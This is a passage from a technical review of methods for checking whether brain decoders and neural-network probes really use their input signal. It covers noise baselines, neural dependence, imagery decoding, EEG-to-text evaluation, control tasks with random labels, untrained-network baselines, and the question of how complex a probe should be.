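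The language decoder starts from about 90,000 numbers covering the whole brain. When a bottleneck reduced these to 1,000, the decoder kept 50% of its performance on a BERT-based measure of similarity in meaning, but only 26% on BLEU and 20% on METEOR, which depend more on matching words. The image decoders reached most of their performance with only 50 numbers, so the language decoder might seem to use much more of the brain signal.

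But the decoder's scores were only slightly above those for noise alone, which scored about 0.79 on the BERT measure, so "50% of performance" means half of a small gain over noise. Mayo and colleagues warn that the method can overestimate the necessary bottleneck size in such cases. The 1,000 numbers had an effective dimension of only about 5 to 20. There was also no ceiling for comparison, because the decoder has no generator that could take the true features as input.

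The decoder produced fluent text at every bottleneck size. In one passage, a speaker describes a new neighbour and mentions that they both went to college. With a bottleneck of one number, the decoder produced a story about someone running to the bathroom and being sick. With the full recording, it produced a story about a university and a move to another state, which shares some of the passage's subject matter.

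Tang's team had stronger evidence that the decoded words depended on brain activity. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, written for the US National Institutes of Health, that the decoder could not reproduce a story if the listener was naming animals or silently telling a different story. It also worked only for the person whose data it was trained on. The language model's prior was available in all these cases, so the prior alone could not have reproduced the stories.

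### Swapping in another trial's activity

Zhang and colleagues propose a more direct measure called neural dependence. A researcher scores a trained decoder on the correct brain activity, then gives it the activity from another trial and scores the output against the original target. Neural dependence is the difference:

Λ = (average score with the correct trial) − (average score with another trial)

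Everything else stays fixed, including the generator's random seeds. Activity from another trial is a fairer replacement than random numbers at this stage, because a trained decoder may produce odd output when its input is unlike any brain response in its training data.

There are two versions. The between-trial version can take the replacement response from any other stimulus, while the within-category version must take it from a different stimulus in the same category. For example, a giraffe photograph gets the response to another giraffe.

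Suppose a test set has ten photographs each of giraffes, airplanes, pizzas and skiers. A decoder always recognizes the category and then draws a typical member of it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, its pictures score 0.70 against photographs of the right category and 0.30 against all others. With the correct activity, its average is 0.70. Of the 39 possible replacements for each photograph, 9 share its category and 30 do not, so the average with another trial is

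(9 × 0.70 + 30 × 0.30) / 39 ≈ 0.39

The between-trial neural dependence is about 0.31, which is clearly a pass. But replacing the neural response to one giraffe with the response to another leaves the score at 0.70, so the within-category dependence is zero. If a better decoder also captured where the giraffe stood, it might score 0.80 with the correct activity and 0.70 with another giraffe's, and the within-category dependence would be 0.10.

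A decoder could pass the within-category test by recovering only the category and the overall brightness, even if it invented every other detail in the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a positive result as necessary but not sufficient to show that the details are correct.

Zhang and colleagues also define a normalized version of Λ, which divides Λ by how far the real score exceeds chance. This gives the share of the above-chance score that depends on the particular trial, but the share can be large even when the score is poor. If a decoder identifies 51% of images correctly when chance is 50%, and substituting another trial's activity lowers this to 50%, its normalized dependence is 100%. They recommend reporting the raw score with both versions of Λ.

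Nobody has yet validated the proposed measure on independent data. Zhang and colleagues list its sensitivity and specificity as open questions, along with whether leaks from the experimental cue could distort it. But similar controls are already in use. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) shuffles the decoder's predictions among 200 test images so that no image keeps its own prediction. This shuffling corresponds to the between-trial version. The paper also reports scores with the true features.

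### Imagined pictures

Imagined pictures are harder to reconstruct because they evoke weaker and spatially coarser brain activity. For *NSD-Imagery*, Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues (2025) scanned the eight NSD participants again to test decoders on imagined pictures. Each participant memorized a letter for each of 18 items: six bars and crosses, six complex pictures, and six words such as "banana". In the imagery trials, they saw only the letter and had three seconds to imagine the item.

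Kneeland and colleagues tested five decoders, all trained only on seen photographs. Human raters saw two reconstructions, one of the target and one of a different item from the same group of six, and chose the one that looked more like the target. Chance was 50%. Because both reconstructions came from the same decoder, a realistic finish gave neither an advantage. Takagi and Nishimoto's method performed at chance even for seen images.

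Kneeland, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues (2026) then built *MIRAGE*, a decoder for imagery, and tested it the same way. It uses ridge regression and guides its generator with 768 numbers describing the image, compared with about 428,000 in MindEye2. It also predicts features of a long caption. A simpler decoder should be less likely to fit noise, and in their tests ridge regression did better than MindEye2's more complex network on both seen and imagined pictures.

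The table gives the raters' accuracy for the decoders that beat chance. The last two columns average only the shapes and pictures that participants both saw and imagined, because the published averages for imagined items include the six words, which have no counterpart among the seen images.

| Decoder | Seen, 12 images | Imagined, all 18 items | Drop | Imagined, same 12 images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
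| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% | 5.9 | 78.6% | 5.7 |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% | 11.3 | 76.6% | 7.6 |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% | 6.2 | 75.5% | 4.7 |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% | 8.4 | 68.4% | 6.1 |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% | 26.1 | 57.5% | 25.5 |

Zhang and colleagues' range of 5.9 to 26.1 points comes from the first comparison. Matching the images reduces most of the drops but barely changes MindEye2's. MindEye2 had the highest score on complex pictures that people were looking at, 90.6%, but was at chance on imagined bars and crosses. So a decoder that scores high on seen images may still fail when the signal is weaker.

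The better results are good evidence that some decoders extract information from imagery. A decoder could identify the complex pictures from their category alone, because the six pictures have different subjects, such as a surfer and a plate of donuts. The bars and crosses are a stricter test, since a decoder that recovered only "a simple shape" would score 50%. MIRAGE scored 73.9% on them.

The prior is still clearly visible in the output. Reconstructions of the bars often had the right orientation but filled the bar with seemingly random objects, as if it were part of a photograph. MIRAGE also did better on surfers, which are common in NSD, than on birds, which are rarer. The reconstructions remained highly identifiable when its developers reduced the diffusion model's influence until the output came almost entirely from the VDVAE. More guidance mainly improved their appearance.

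MIRAGE generates 16 candidates for each output and keeps the one closest to the image features decoded from the brain. This is legitimate because the selection doesn't use the target. The showcase pictures in both papers, however, are the best of ten outputs as judged against the target. The average scores include all ten, and both papers show median and worst cases in their appendices.

A mental image can't be observed directly, and no control on the decoder can make up for that. Low neural dependence could mean that the decoder did not use the brain signal, or that it accurately decoded something other than the assigned picture.

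Zhang and colleagues made a ten-item checklist from these concerns, including a null input, a recovery check, tests on new categories and a fixed rule for choosing which pictures to show. They applied it to ten imagery studies, and none reported every applicable item in a form that readers could fully check. Only one study, which predicted labels rather than pictures, fully reported a suitable null control. None reported a recovery check or an analysis of the overlap between training and test images. The review was a single exploratory pass without a second rater, and several of the studies predate the concerns behind the checklist. The review covered only what the studies reported, and some of their decoders might well pass the missing tests.

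### Text from random noise

Noise baselines have cast the most doubt on work that decodes text from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a model that decodes EEG recorded while people read film reviews and Wikipedia articles. An encoder converts the EEG features for each word into input for BART, a pretrained language model, which generates the sentence.

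Earlier evaluations of this model had used teacher forcing. A language model writes one word at a time, normally basing each word on those it has already written. With teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces those words with the correct ones before the model predicts the next. This is a common way to train language models, but in a test it gives the model most of the answer. For example, a model given "once upon a" can predict "time" without any EEG.

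Jo and colleagues trained and tested the model on every combination of EEG and random numbers, with and without teacher forcing. The table shows BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Training input | Test input | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
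| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, and replacing the EEG with noise made no meaningful difference. The model scored just as well when it was never given EEG in training or testing. Without teacher forcing, its output for a sentence from a film review was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946."

Two other language models gave similar results. The only hint of a contribution from EEG came from T5 without teacher forcing. On one set of reading tasks, its score fell from 16.6 to 15.4 when noise replaced the EEG at test time. A version of T5 trained and tested on noise scored 15.5, so the possible contribution was about one point.

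These results show that the models had learned to ignore the EEG, which may still contain information about the words. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several prominent systems still rely on teacher forcing because their output is too poor to assess without it.

Some newer work tries to decode less from the EEG. *Brain-CLIPLM* decodes keywords, then has a language model build a sentence around them. Based on comparisons with control keywords, it reports that the EEG supplies information about the particular sentence beyond the language model's prior.

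*Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* predicts one word at a time, which avoids the problem of a sentence prior. Its decoder picks the right word from a 50-word vocabulary 20% of the time, compared with 2% for uniform random guessing. Averaging several responses to the same word raises accuracy quickly, which suggests noise is the main obstacle. The decoded sentences often make no clear sense, and the paper suggests using a language model to improve them.

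## Has the probe read the label or learned the task?

Probes start with far less prior knowledge than image generators or language models. But with enough labelled examples, a powerful probe can learn to produce the right labels from almost any representation that preserves the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed testing for this with a second task whose labels are random.

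### Training a probe

Probing studies often use part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The right tag can depend on context. "Fish" is a verb in "they fish" and a noun in "fish swim".

To probe a language model for parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences that people have tagged and saves the activation vector at each word. The probe receives one vector at a time and gives each tag a probability. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct tags more probable, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

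Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector based on the whole sentence. They used about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags. Their linear probe computes

p(tag | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

where *h* is the activation vector, *A* has one row of weights for each tag, *b* has one constant for each tag, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. They compared it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer between input and output:

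p(tag | h) = softmax(W<sub>2</sub> g(W<sub>1</sub>h))

Here *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The MLPs in these experiments have 1,000 hidden units by default. An MLP of that size can respond to combinations of features that a linear probe can't, and it can store many more arbitrary associations between words and tags.

### Random tags for words

A control task keeps the sentences, the activation vectors and the set of tags, but replaces the correct tags with random ones. Hewitt and Liang draw one tag for each word type (a distinct word in the vocabulary), and the word keeps this tag in every context. They draw common tags more often than rare ones, to match the real data.

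Suppose the vocabulary is "they", "fish" and "swim", and the random draw makes "they" a verb, "fish" an adverb and "swim" a noun. The probe trains on one sentence and is tested on another.

| Sentence | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| they fish (training) | pronoun, verb | verb, adverb |
| fish swim (test) | noun, verb | adverb, noun |

A probe that has memorized its training words will label "fish" correctly on the control task, because the word is always tagged as an adverb there. On the real task it will get "fish" wrong, because it has seen the word only as a verb. If the representation gives verbs similar vectors, a probe might correctly tag a new word such as "swim" on the real task. On the control task it can only guess, because neither the word nor its context indicates which tag the researcher drew at random.

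New words therefore put a ceiling on control accuracy. If a share *u* of the test words never occurred in training, and the best guess for a new word is right with probability *g*, the ceiling is

1 − u(1 − g)

The ceiling is 96.6%, for example, when 4% of the words are new and guesses for them are right 15% of the time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that a simple look-up table reaches this ceiling by returning the training tag for a familiar word and the most common tag for a new one.

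Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Low selectivity shows that the probe could have memorized tags for most words, but not that it did so on the real task, where it may have found an easier solution in the representation.

### What the probes could memorize

Hewitt and Liang began by probing ELMo's first contextual layer. They also tested a harder task, dependency prediction, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase". The answer is a position in the sentence, so the control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. For this task, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words by combining their vectors through a weight matrix.

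| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with two | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency, MLP with two | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

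On part of speech, the one-layer MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control. Its extra capacity mainly helped it memorize, so its advantage on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo encodes anything the linear probe missed. The linear probe could also memorize a lot, and because accuracy counts every occurrence of a word, learning the tags of the most common words raises the score considerably.

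The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", like "Systems" in a company name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of a plural and a proper noun into a distinction that ELMo had not made, but they did not test this.

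The dependency results are harder to interpret. The MLPs were clearly more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntax is not available to a bilinear function. But the MLPs could also memorize the random rules almost perfectly. One had negative selectivity, meaning it was more accurate at memorizing an arbitrary rule for each word than at finding the word's grammatical parent. Selectivity depends on how hard both tasks are, so the 6.6 for dependencies can't be compared directly with the 26.0 for parts of speech.

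### Making memorization harder

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to limit what a probe can memorize. For part of speech, shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 while lowering accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix in a similar way raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity on part of speech, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. On dependencies, it made the probes much less accurate. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better there. It raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Stopping training early made little difference on part of speech but improved the MLPs' selectivity on dependencies.

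Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular method at the time. It did not reliably help the MLPs, and on part of speech it slightly reduced their selectivity. A likely reason is that dropout reduces overfitting to the quirks of individual training examples. On the control task, a memorized tag stays correct in the test sentences, so memorizing it is not overfitting in the usual sense.

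For the bilinear probe, however, dropout raised selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and accuracy from 89.0 to 90.4. With the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose for this probe, selectivity was only 7.9 and accuracy was 91.0. No single method was best for every probe, and choosing settings by selectivity still required judging how much accuracy to give up. Others have proposed measuring a probe's complexity directly, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tests one such measure on the same control tasks.

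### An untrained network as a baseline

A year before control tasks appeared, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used a different baseline, a network with random weights. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, they trained MLP probes on this network and on several trained ones. All the networks were LSTMs, which process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary of it.

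The table shows the probe's part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer of the untrained network and of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the accuracy of a rule that gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Share of probe training data | Untrained network | Language model | Commonest tag for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
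| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the training data, the untrained network was only three points behind. With 1% of the data, it fell more than 20 points behind and did worse than the simple rule. The gap also widened on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories, from 7.6 points to 23.0.

A probe can tag words well from an untrained network's vectors because the network mixes its inputs in an arbitrary but consistent way. The same words in the same order always produce the same vector, so the vector still contains information about the word and its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To check for this information, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector. The probes did better with untrained networks than with any of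 the trained ones, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging can't come from preserving more information about the surrounding words.

The two baselines exclude different explanations. If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, it has found something that depends on training, because the words, the architecture and the probe's own learning were not enough to reach the same score. This baseline can also be used with sparse autoencoders. High selectivity means the probe could not have reached its score by memorizing a tag for each word, but it doesn't show where the useful structure came from. For example, in the arithmetic network described earlier, probes scored at chance on random labels, yet they could read some of the real remainders from a network with random weights.

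The difference matters for part of speech as well. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors, which ELMo computes before it takes context into account. A linear probe on this network had a selectivity of 20.6, not far below the 26.0 for ELMo's first layer, even though the LSTM had not learned how to combine words.

### What else affects control accuracy

The control task is meant to measure the probe, but its score also depends on the representation. To apply a memorized tag, the probe must identify the word from its representation, which is easier with some representations than others. This complicates comparisons between layers, as the linear probe's results on part-of-speech tagging show. The control accuracies are calculated from the published accuracies and selectivities.

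| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the original word vectors, and use their identities to predict their tags. Accuracy on the second layer would then depend less on word identity and more on features that ELMo learned from context.

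The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The second layer was 0.6 points worse on the real task, and its higher selectivity came entirely from a control score that was 6.0 points lower. The lower control score shows that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, not that part of speech is easier to read there. The reversal also didn't occur with the bilinear probe on dependencies, where the first layer was ahead on both accuracy and selectivity, though its lead in selectivity was only half a point.

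#### A probe that works through the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) made the problem more obvious in *Probing via Prompting* with a different kind of probe. They used the language model GPT-2 as its own probe, giving it a sentence followed by the word to be tagged and having it predict a symbol for the tag. Training adjusted only a prefix, a series of artificial tokens at the start of the input, and left GPT-2's weights fixed. They compared this prompting probe with a linear probe and an MLP, on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

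| Probe | Trained, real task | Trained, control | Selectivity | Random, real task | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions about prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three probes, which suggests that it is the best at memorizing. But on the random network, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58% on the real task. This suggests that prompting learns almost nothing by itself.

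Li and colleagues expected the prompting probe to do badly on the control task. When it scored 74.48%, they questioned the assumption behind such tasks, that the probe learns random labels without any help from the representation. If that were true, a probe should do equally well on the control task whatever network it reads. But all three probes did much worse on the random network, and prompting fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

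This is strong evidence against treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. But the random network may still be a misleading baseline for prompting. The prefix works by steering GPT-2's computations, and a network with random weights has no useful computations to steer. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The prompting probe's failure on the random network doesn't show how much it can learn with a trained one, and the control task shows that it can learn an arbitrary tag for most words. So when a probe works through the network, neither baseline cleanly separates the probe's contribution from the network's.

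On the random network, the other two probes scored only two or three points higher on the real tags than on the random ones, so nearly all of their success there could have come from identifying words and remembering their tags.

#### When the representation determines the random label

Information theory shows where the assumption goes wrong. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, measure a probe by its cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the probe gives the correct tags high probability. For tags *T* and a representation *R*, they write it as

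loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about the tags before seeing the representation, and *I(T; R)* is how much of this uncertainty the representation removes. *KL* is the extra loss from the difference between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones. A low loss can therefore come from a representation with a lot of information about the tags or from a probe that has learned the task well, and in this sense Hewitt and Liang's question is meaningful.

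The loss for the random tags *C* has the same form. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives a version of selectivity that contains the term *I(T; R)* − *I(C; R)*. Zhu and Rudzicz treat *I(C; R)* as a constant because they take random tags to be independent of the representation. The tags are independent of it before the researcher draws them, but afterwards each word has a fixed tag, so a representation that identifies the word also identifies its tag, and *I(C; R)* is as large as it can be.

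This does little harm when comparing several probes on the same representation, since *I(C; R)* is the same for all of them. It can mislead when comparing two layers, or a trained network with a random one, because word identity may be easier to recover from one than from the other. Selectivity is therefore safer for choosing a probe than for ranking representations.

#### Is memorization a fault?

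Pimentel and colleagues object that giving each word one tag removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, since "love" can no longer be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best solution to the control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing. They question why memorization should be penalized, since learning individual words is an important part of knowing a language.

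Much of tagging can be done from word identity alone. In Zhang and Bowman's data, giving every word its most common tag was right 89.9% of the time. A probe that uses word identity is therefore using information that helps with the task, and a representation could reasonably store it.

This is a good reason not to treat low selectivity as proof of a bad probe, but the problem of attribution remains. If the network supplies only a word's identity and the probe supplies its tag, the table linking the two is in the probe's weights. A researcher who wants to know what the network has learned about grammar still needs to separate these contributions. Testing the probe on words that weren't in its training data would do this more directly, because a memorized table has no entry for them.

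### Choosing what to randomize

Control tasks are now a routine part of probing. Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing studies. They describe the method as assigning random labels to inputs, a description that covers controls of very different strength.

The weakest version of this control shuffles the labels across individual examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) used it on probes trained to predict whether two countries share a border. Accuracy was between 81% and 87% for the six models tested, and close to 50% with shuffled labels. But shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe with a huge capacity to memorize would score at chance, and selectivity here is just accuracy above chance. The same country appears in many pairs, so a probe could do fairly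 well by learning which countries have many neighbours, and this control would not reveal it.

Giving each item a fixed random label tests how much a probe can memorize only if the items recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D and finds a selectivity above 25 points at one position in the network and below 10 at another. If each question appears only once, the probe can't use memorized answers on the held-out questions, so the selectivity only measures how far its accuracy is above chance.

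Hewitt and Liang's design works because words recur. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, used it to check an MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa. The probe scored 96% on real parts of speech and 63% on random ones. They trained the control probe for as many steps as the real one, which keeps the comparison even but may understate what the probe could memorize with longer training.

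The shortcuts available to a probe depend on the task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks how easily probes can read 12 concepts from two language models during training. Some of the probes predict how likely a word is after the one or two words before it. Because that likelihood depends on the whole combination, the control assigns a random value to each pair or triple of words. A control that assigned values to single words could not show how well the probe memorizes pairs.

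*Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a language model for categories of meaning taken from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. Words in a category may also be similar in length, frequency or capitalization. One control therefore replaces each category with random tokens matched on these and other features, and another shuffles labels only among matched tokens. The paper also trains a probe on these features alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar input-only baseline, a probe that is given only short strings of characters from the text. This baseline would show whether the wording alone is enough to predict the answer, which shuffling the labels can't show.

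#### Position in a chain of thought

A probe on a language model's reasoning can exploit position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied this in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They saved the activation vector at each token of the model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before its answer, and inserted that vector into a second run in which the same model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't.

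For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector alone. They tested each probe only on questions outside its training data, because vectors from the same chain are strongly correlated. They report AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen recovering vector higher than a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen.

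Vectors from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore beat chance by estimating a vector's position in the chain. Assigning random tags to words would not test this, so Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls based on position.

Suppose that at the 40th token, the vectors from two out of ten questions are recovering. The origin control gives all ten vectors the same random label and draws a label separately for every other position. This is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a probe can memorize an arbitrary label for each position. The within-position control keeps two recovering labels at the 40th token but assigns them to two of the ten questions at random. This preserves the real success rate at each position, so a probe can still learn that early vectors are recovering more often, but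 not which vectors at the same position are recovering.

| Labels | LLaMA, AUROC | LLaMA, selectivity | Qwen, AUROC | Qwen, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | – | 0.796 | – |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.284 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes had some capacity to memorize labels for positions. But the real pattern of success by position raised AUROC only to 0.552 and 0.532, so most of the information the probes used must distinguish vectors at the same position. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, although it was only 0.042 in the weakest case, a task about judging causes.

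*Refit the Probe* (2026) protects against the same shortcut in a different way. It studies networks that track a changing state, such as which brackets are still open. For its control, it gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, which also preserves any link between labels and position. On the bracket task, the control probe scored about 24%, no better than guessing from position, while the real probe scored 100%.

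These examples suggest that, to design a control, a researcher has to name the shortcut the probe might exploit and then randomize at that level. Giving each word or position a random label shows how well the probe could use the shortcut. Keeping the shortcut's real statistics and shuffling everything else shows how much the shortcut actually helps.

A control covers only the shortcuts its designer thought of. Questions in the chain-of-thought study vary in difficulty, and 350 of the 9,120 had no recovering vector for LLaMA. A probe could score better by recognizing signs that a question is hard, even if it had never seen that question. The within-position control moves labels between questions, so it destroys this pattern along with the one Mehrafarin and Konstas were looking for. Shuffling labels among vectors from the same question would preserve each question's success rate and show how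 much of the probe's score comes from difficulty alone.

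## How complex should a probe be?

A smaller probe can memorize less, but it may also miss information the representation contains. Researchers disagree about whether memorization or missed information is the worse problem, partly because they disagree about what a probe should measure.

### Easy access or total information?

Alain and Bengio (2016) argued for simple probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached linear classifiers to many layers of image-recognition networks and trained each one to predict the image's category. In ResNet-50, the probe's error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

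These probes take one average per channel as input, and the later blocks have more channels, so the probes on those blocks had more inputs. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

A linear probe's improvement at deeper layers can't come from extra information, because each layer computes its output from the layers before it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion in time to escape. The network's final layer is itself a linear classifier, so training favours representations that such a classifier can use. A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can already use the representation at each layer.

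However, a network's layers can make information easier to access even without training. In an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the random layers lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite choice. They define the aim of probing as estimating *I(T; R)*, the mutual information between the labels *T* and the representation *R*. By Zhu and Rudzicz's formula, a probe's expected loss is at least *H(T)* − *I(T; R)*, so

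I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − loss

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in a representation, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. A weak probe only makes the estimate worse. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, whether or not it has "learned the task".

### Why information content can't rank layers

This argument has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. Let *X* be a sentence and *R* the representation that a network computes from it. There are two ways to divide up what *X* and *R* together reveal about the label:

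I(T; X, R) = I(T; X) + I(T; R | X)

I(T; X, R) = I(T; R) + I(T; X | R)

The term *I(T; R | X)* is what the representation adds for someone who already has the sentence. The network computes *R* from *X* alone, so this term is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(T; X) = I(T; R) + I(T; X | R)

The last term can't be negative, so the representation has no more information about the label than the sentence does. This is the data-processing inequality. If different sentences always produce different representations, then *R* determines *X*, the last term is zero, and the two amounts are equal.

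A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the language model BERT is injective. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this property for models that read text from left to right, as most chatbots do.

Their proof uses the squared distance between the vectors that the network produces at the last token of two different prompts. As a function of the network's weights, this distance is so smooth that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume. They show that it isn't zero everywhere by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. Gradient descent can't map a region of weights that has volume to a set that has none, so training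 almost surely doesn't create such collisions either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions. Their algorithm, SIPIT, rebuilds the prompt from the activations. It goes from left to right, running the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the network's weights and the vectors at every position in a layer. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

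The theorem treats activations as real numbers, but computers store them with limited precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-token vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. An arbitrary prompt of 128,000 tokens takes over 2 million bits to specify, so some of these prompts must share a vector. The theorem also applies only to vectors that come from real prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible on arbitrary vectors.

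*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) states its injectivity result separately for each layer, and the result holds for random weights as well as trained ones. This strongly suggests that, for short prompts, the first layer, the last layer and an untrained copy of the network all contain exactly as much information about any label as the text does, so mutual information can't rank them.

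Probes still give different scores on these representations because they don't find all the information. In their own experiments, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Under their assumption, BERT's vector determines the word, so it must contain at least as much information as fastText's. Yet in six of eleven languages, they estimated that BERT's vectors contained less information about parts of speech. In Basque, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT's vectors and 0.29 with fastText's. They attribute such results to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data. So even their estimates partly measure how easy it is to extract information from a representation, and they call for a proper definition of this ease.

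### Plotting accuracy against complexity

One approach is to measure a probe's complexity and report it alongside its accuracy. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) do this in *Pareto Probing*. For a linear probe with weight matrix *W*, they train many versions to minimize

−Σ log p(t<sub>i</sub> | h<sub>i</sub>) + λ‖W‖<sub>*</sub>

The sum runs over the training examples, with *h*<sub>i</sub> the representation and *t*<sub>i</sub> its correct tag. The nuclear norm ‖*W*‖<sub>*</sub> is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Raising λ penalizes complexity more heavily. For other kinds of probe, they shuffle the labels and measure how much the probe can memorize by its accuracy on the training data.

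A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes for each representation form a frontier, and the area under it, the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in one number.

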